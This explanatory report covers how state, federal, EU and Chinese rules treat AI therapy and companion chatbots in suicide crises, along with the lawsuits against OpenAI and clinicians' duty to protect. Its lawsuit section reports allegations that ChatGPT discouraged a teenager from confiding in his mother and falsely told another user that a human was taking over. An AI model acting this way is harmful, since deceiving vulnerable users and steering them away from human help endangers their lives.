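Moen (2026), in *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*, reports that Rhode Island and Vermont passed laws similar to Illinois's in June 2026. Tennessee's ban covers only advertising or presenting an AI as a qualified mental health professional. Utah allows mental-health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are AI and bars companies from selling what users type. A company that files a safety policy with Utah gains a possible legal defense.

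California's legislature passed its own therapy bill, SB 903, by 74 to 1 in the Assembly and 40 to 0 in the Senate, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 30, 2026 (LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026)). According to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), the bill would have required a licensed professional to review and approve AI used for triage or screening. Review makes sense before a tool tells someone they can wait for help, but requiring approval before it tells someone to get help now would be dangerous.

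### Bad news and end-of-life decisions

SB 243, New York's companion law and the Illinois act contain no rule about who must tell a patient that she has cancer or talk to a family about stopping a ventilator. Another California bill, AB 1979, is more relevant to hospitals. Tobey and colleagues describe it as barring health care providers from using AI to "independently perform" clinical functions that state law reserves for licensed professionals. The Professions Cloud's *California Vetoed Its AI Therapy Bill (SB 903)* (2026) reports that Newsom signed AB 1979.

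How far AB 1979 protects a patient depends on which parts of a conversation require a license. Diagnosing cancer requires one, and so does ordering doctors to withdraw a ventilator. Explaining a finished pathology report in plain words may not, so a hospital might be able to let its AI break the news without violating the law. The state laws that delay the release of test results give a doctor time to call the patient but don't require the call.

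| Law | Whom it covers | Duty after a crisis disclosure | Does it require a human? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Companion chatbots, possibly including some general ones | Refer the user to a crisis service | No |
| New York companion law | Chatbots designed to simulate a relationship | Make reasonable efforts to detect it, and refer the user | No |
| Oregon SB 1546 | Companion chatbots | Refer the user, then do more if the thoughts continue | Depends on clinical best practice |
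| Illinois therapy act | Anyone offering therapy, and licensed therapists who use AI | None | Yes, to conduct therapy |
| California AB 1979 | Health care providers that use AI | None specific to crises | Yes, for functions that require a license |

### When is a chatbot a medical device?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates a product as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The agency judges intent largely from the maker's claims. An app sold as a treatment for depression is therefore a device, while one sold for relaxation and general wellness usually isn't, even though a user might disclose suicidal thoughts to either. A general chatbot whose maker disclaims medical use usually isn't a device either.

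The law is less clear about a hospital's own tool. US law exempts some software that helps clinicians make decisions from regulation as a medical device, but not software that advises patients directly. A tool that told the woman with the biopsy report which treatment she needed could therefore count as a device.

In September 2026, MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. For several years, the FDA has been considering how to regulate such products. When its Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed digital mental health devices in November 2025, the agency asked it to consider a hypothetical chatbot that doctors could prescribe to adults with major depression. A patient could easily tell such a chatbot about suicidal thoughts before telling anyone else.

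In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices. The agency is considering competence tests partly inspired by how clinicians are "evaluated and credentialed" (quoted in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). PYMNTS's *FDA Weighs Clinician-Style Tests for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026) describes two steps: the maker would test the device's clinical knowledge, reasoning, communication and safety on benchmarks, then confirm that it works with actual patients and clinicians. The second step wouldn't always require a prospective clinical trial.

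Testing with patients is essential to confirm an AI's judgment about when to escalate, because chatbots that do well on written cases can do much worse with people. But even a fairly large study may include few crises. If 2% of 500 patients disclosed suicidal thoughts, the study would include only ten disclosures. Even if the AI handled all ten correctly, its true miss rate could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

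According to *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026), the FDA would therefore need to require monitoring after release, which is one of the subjects of the paper's 26 questions. The comparison with clinicians is also limited, because an update can change a chatbot's judgment far more than a doctor's changes in the months after passing an exam. The chatbot's maker should have to repeat the tests whenever the model changes.

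The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* imposes no requirements and describes itself as neither guidance nor a proposal to change policy. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that patients, health care providers and companies submitted hundreds of responses before the comment period ended on October 19.

### Europe and China

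The European Union's AI Act sets rules according to how risky a use is. It classes emergency patient triage systems as high-risk, and people must be able to oversee and override them. A hospital tool that decided how soon an emergency department would see a suicidal patient could count as high-risk. A companion app would not on that basis, though its maker must still ensure that users know they are talking to an AI. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules, in some cases to December 2027.

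China's internet regulator has proposed the most direct handoff rule. Its December 2025 draft on humanlike AI services would require companies to have a human take over the conversation when a user explicitly threatens suicide or self-harm, and to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.

Such a rule would require a very large staff. If each of the 1.8 million people a week who might show ChatGPT explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent needed 20 minutes with a counselor, OpenAI would need about 15,000 counselors working 40 hours a week. Automatic contact could also alert someone who is abusing the user. Still, unlike most US laws, the draft treats reaching a human as part of the company's job.

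### The cases against OpenAI

Families in the United States have asked courts to decide what duties chatbot companies had to people who died. In the best-known case, the parents of Adam Raine, the 16-year-old for whom Adam's Law is named, sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, four months after he died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his mother, and that OpenAI never ended the conversations or alerted his family even though its software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content.

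OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. In its November 2025 answer, the company argued that he had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, that he broke its terms of use, and that the chatbot directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times.

If that last figure is right, it shows that a count of referrals is weak evidence of how users fared. A company could include every one of these referrals in its annual report under SB 243, and its readers would not know that the user had died. The referrals may help OpenAI argue that it acted reasonably, but the parents can reply that a user who needs a hundred referrals needs a different response.

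More families sued in November 2025, including the parents of Zane Shamblin, who died at 23. CNN reviewed his chat logs and reported that ChatGPT once told him it was letting a human take over. When he asked whether it could do that, it said it couldn't. A false promise of a handoff may be worse than no offer, because the person may wait for someone who isn't coming.

In February 2026, OpenAI announced that a court had coordinated a number of mental-health cases involving ChatGPT into a single California proceeding and would soon assign a judge. Coordination lets one judge manage related cases but doesn't settle who is right. The families' lawyers planned to file more cases. OpenAI asked the public to reserve judgment, since early filings often leave out important circumstances.

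SB 243 took effect only in January 2026, so the Raines rely on older kinds of claim, such as negligence and defective design. These claims will remain important because SB 243's duties add to those under other laws, so a company that shows every required referral can still be negligent.

### A clinician's duty to protect

Human therapists have faced a similar question for 50 years. In 1969, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, killed Tatiana Tarasoff after telling a university psychologist that he intended to. Campus police had briefly detained him, but nobody warned her. In 1976, the California Supreme Court ruled that a therapist who knows, or by professional standards should know, that a patient poses a serious danger to someone else must take reasonable care to protect that person. This can mean warning the intended victim or calling the police. Other states' rules vary,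 and some allow a warning but don't require one.

The duty is different when patients are a danger to themselves. In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), a California appeals court recognized that a psychiatrist must take reasonable steps to prevent a patient's suicide, but it refused to require a psychiatrist to warn parents that their daughter was suicidal. Depending on the danger, reasonable steps might include a safety plan, a next-day appointment or hospital admission.

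Much of this doesn't carry over to a general chatbot. The therapist's duty comes from a professional relationship with a patient, and a chatbot's user may never have had such a relationship with anyone at the company. Courts can judge a therapist by what other competent therapists would do, but no comparable profession sets standards for chatbots. A therapist usually knows the patient's name and address, has some idea of their history, and can arrange care. OpenAI may know only a user's email address, and a false alarm could lead it to tell the user's family about thoughts the user never had.

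A hospital can't make the same excuses for its own tool, because the patient is already in its care. If she tells the hospital's AI that she plans to kill herself tonight and no one reads the message until Monday, the fact that software received it shouldn't excuse the hospital.

If a general chatbot company's duty depended only on what its staff knew, the company could reduce its liability by employing nobody to read flagged conversations. Courts should instead ask whether the company took reasonable care in designing the whole system, including how it detects danger, what the chatbot does when someone refuses help, and how quickly a reviewer sees the most urgent cases. Reasonable care wouldn't require a company to prevent every suicide or call the police about every dark remark. But if its software flagged hundreds of a teenager's messages and no human read them, the company should have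 to explain why.
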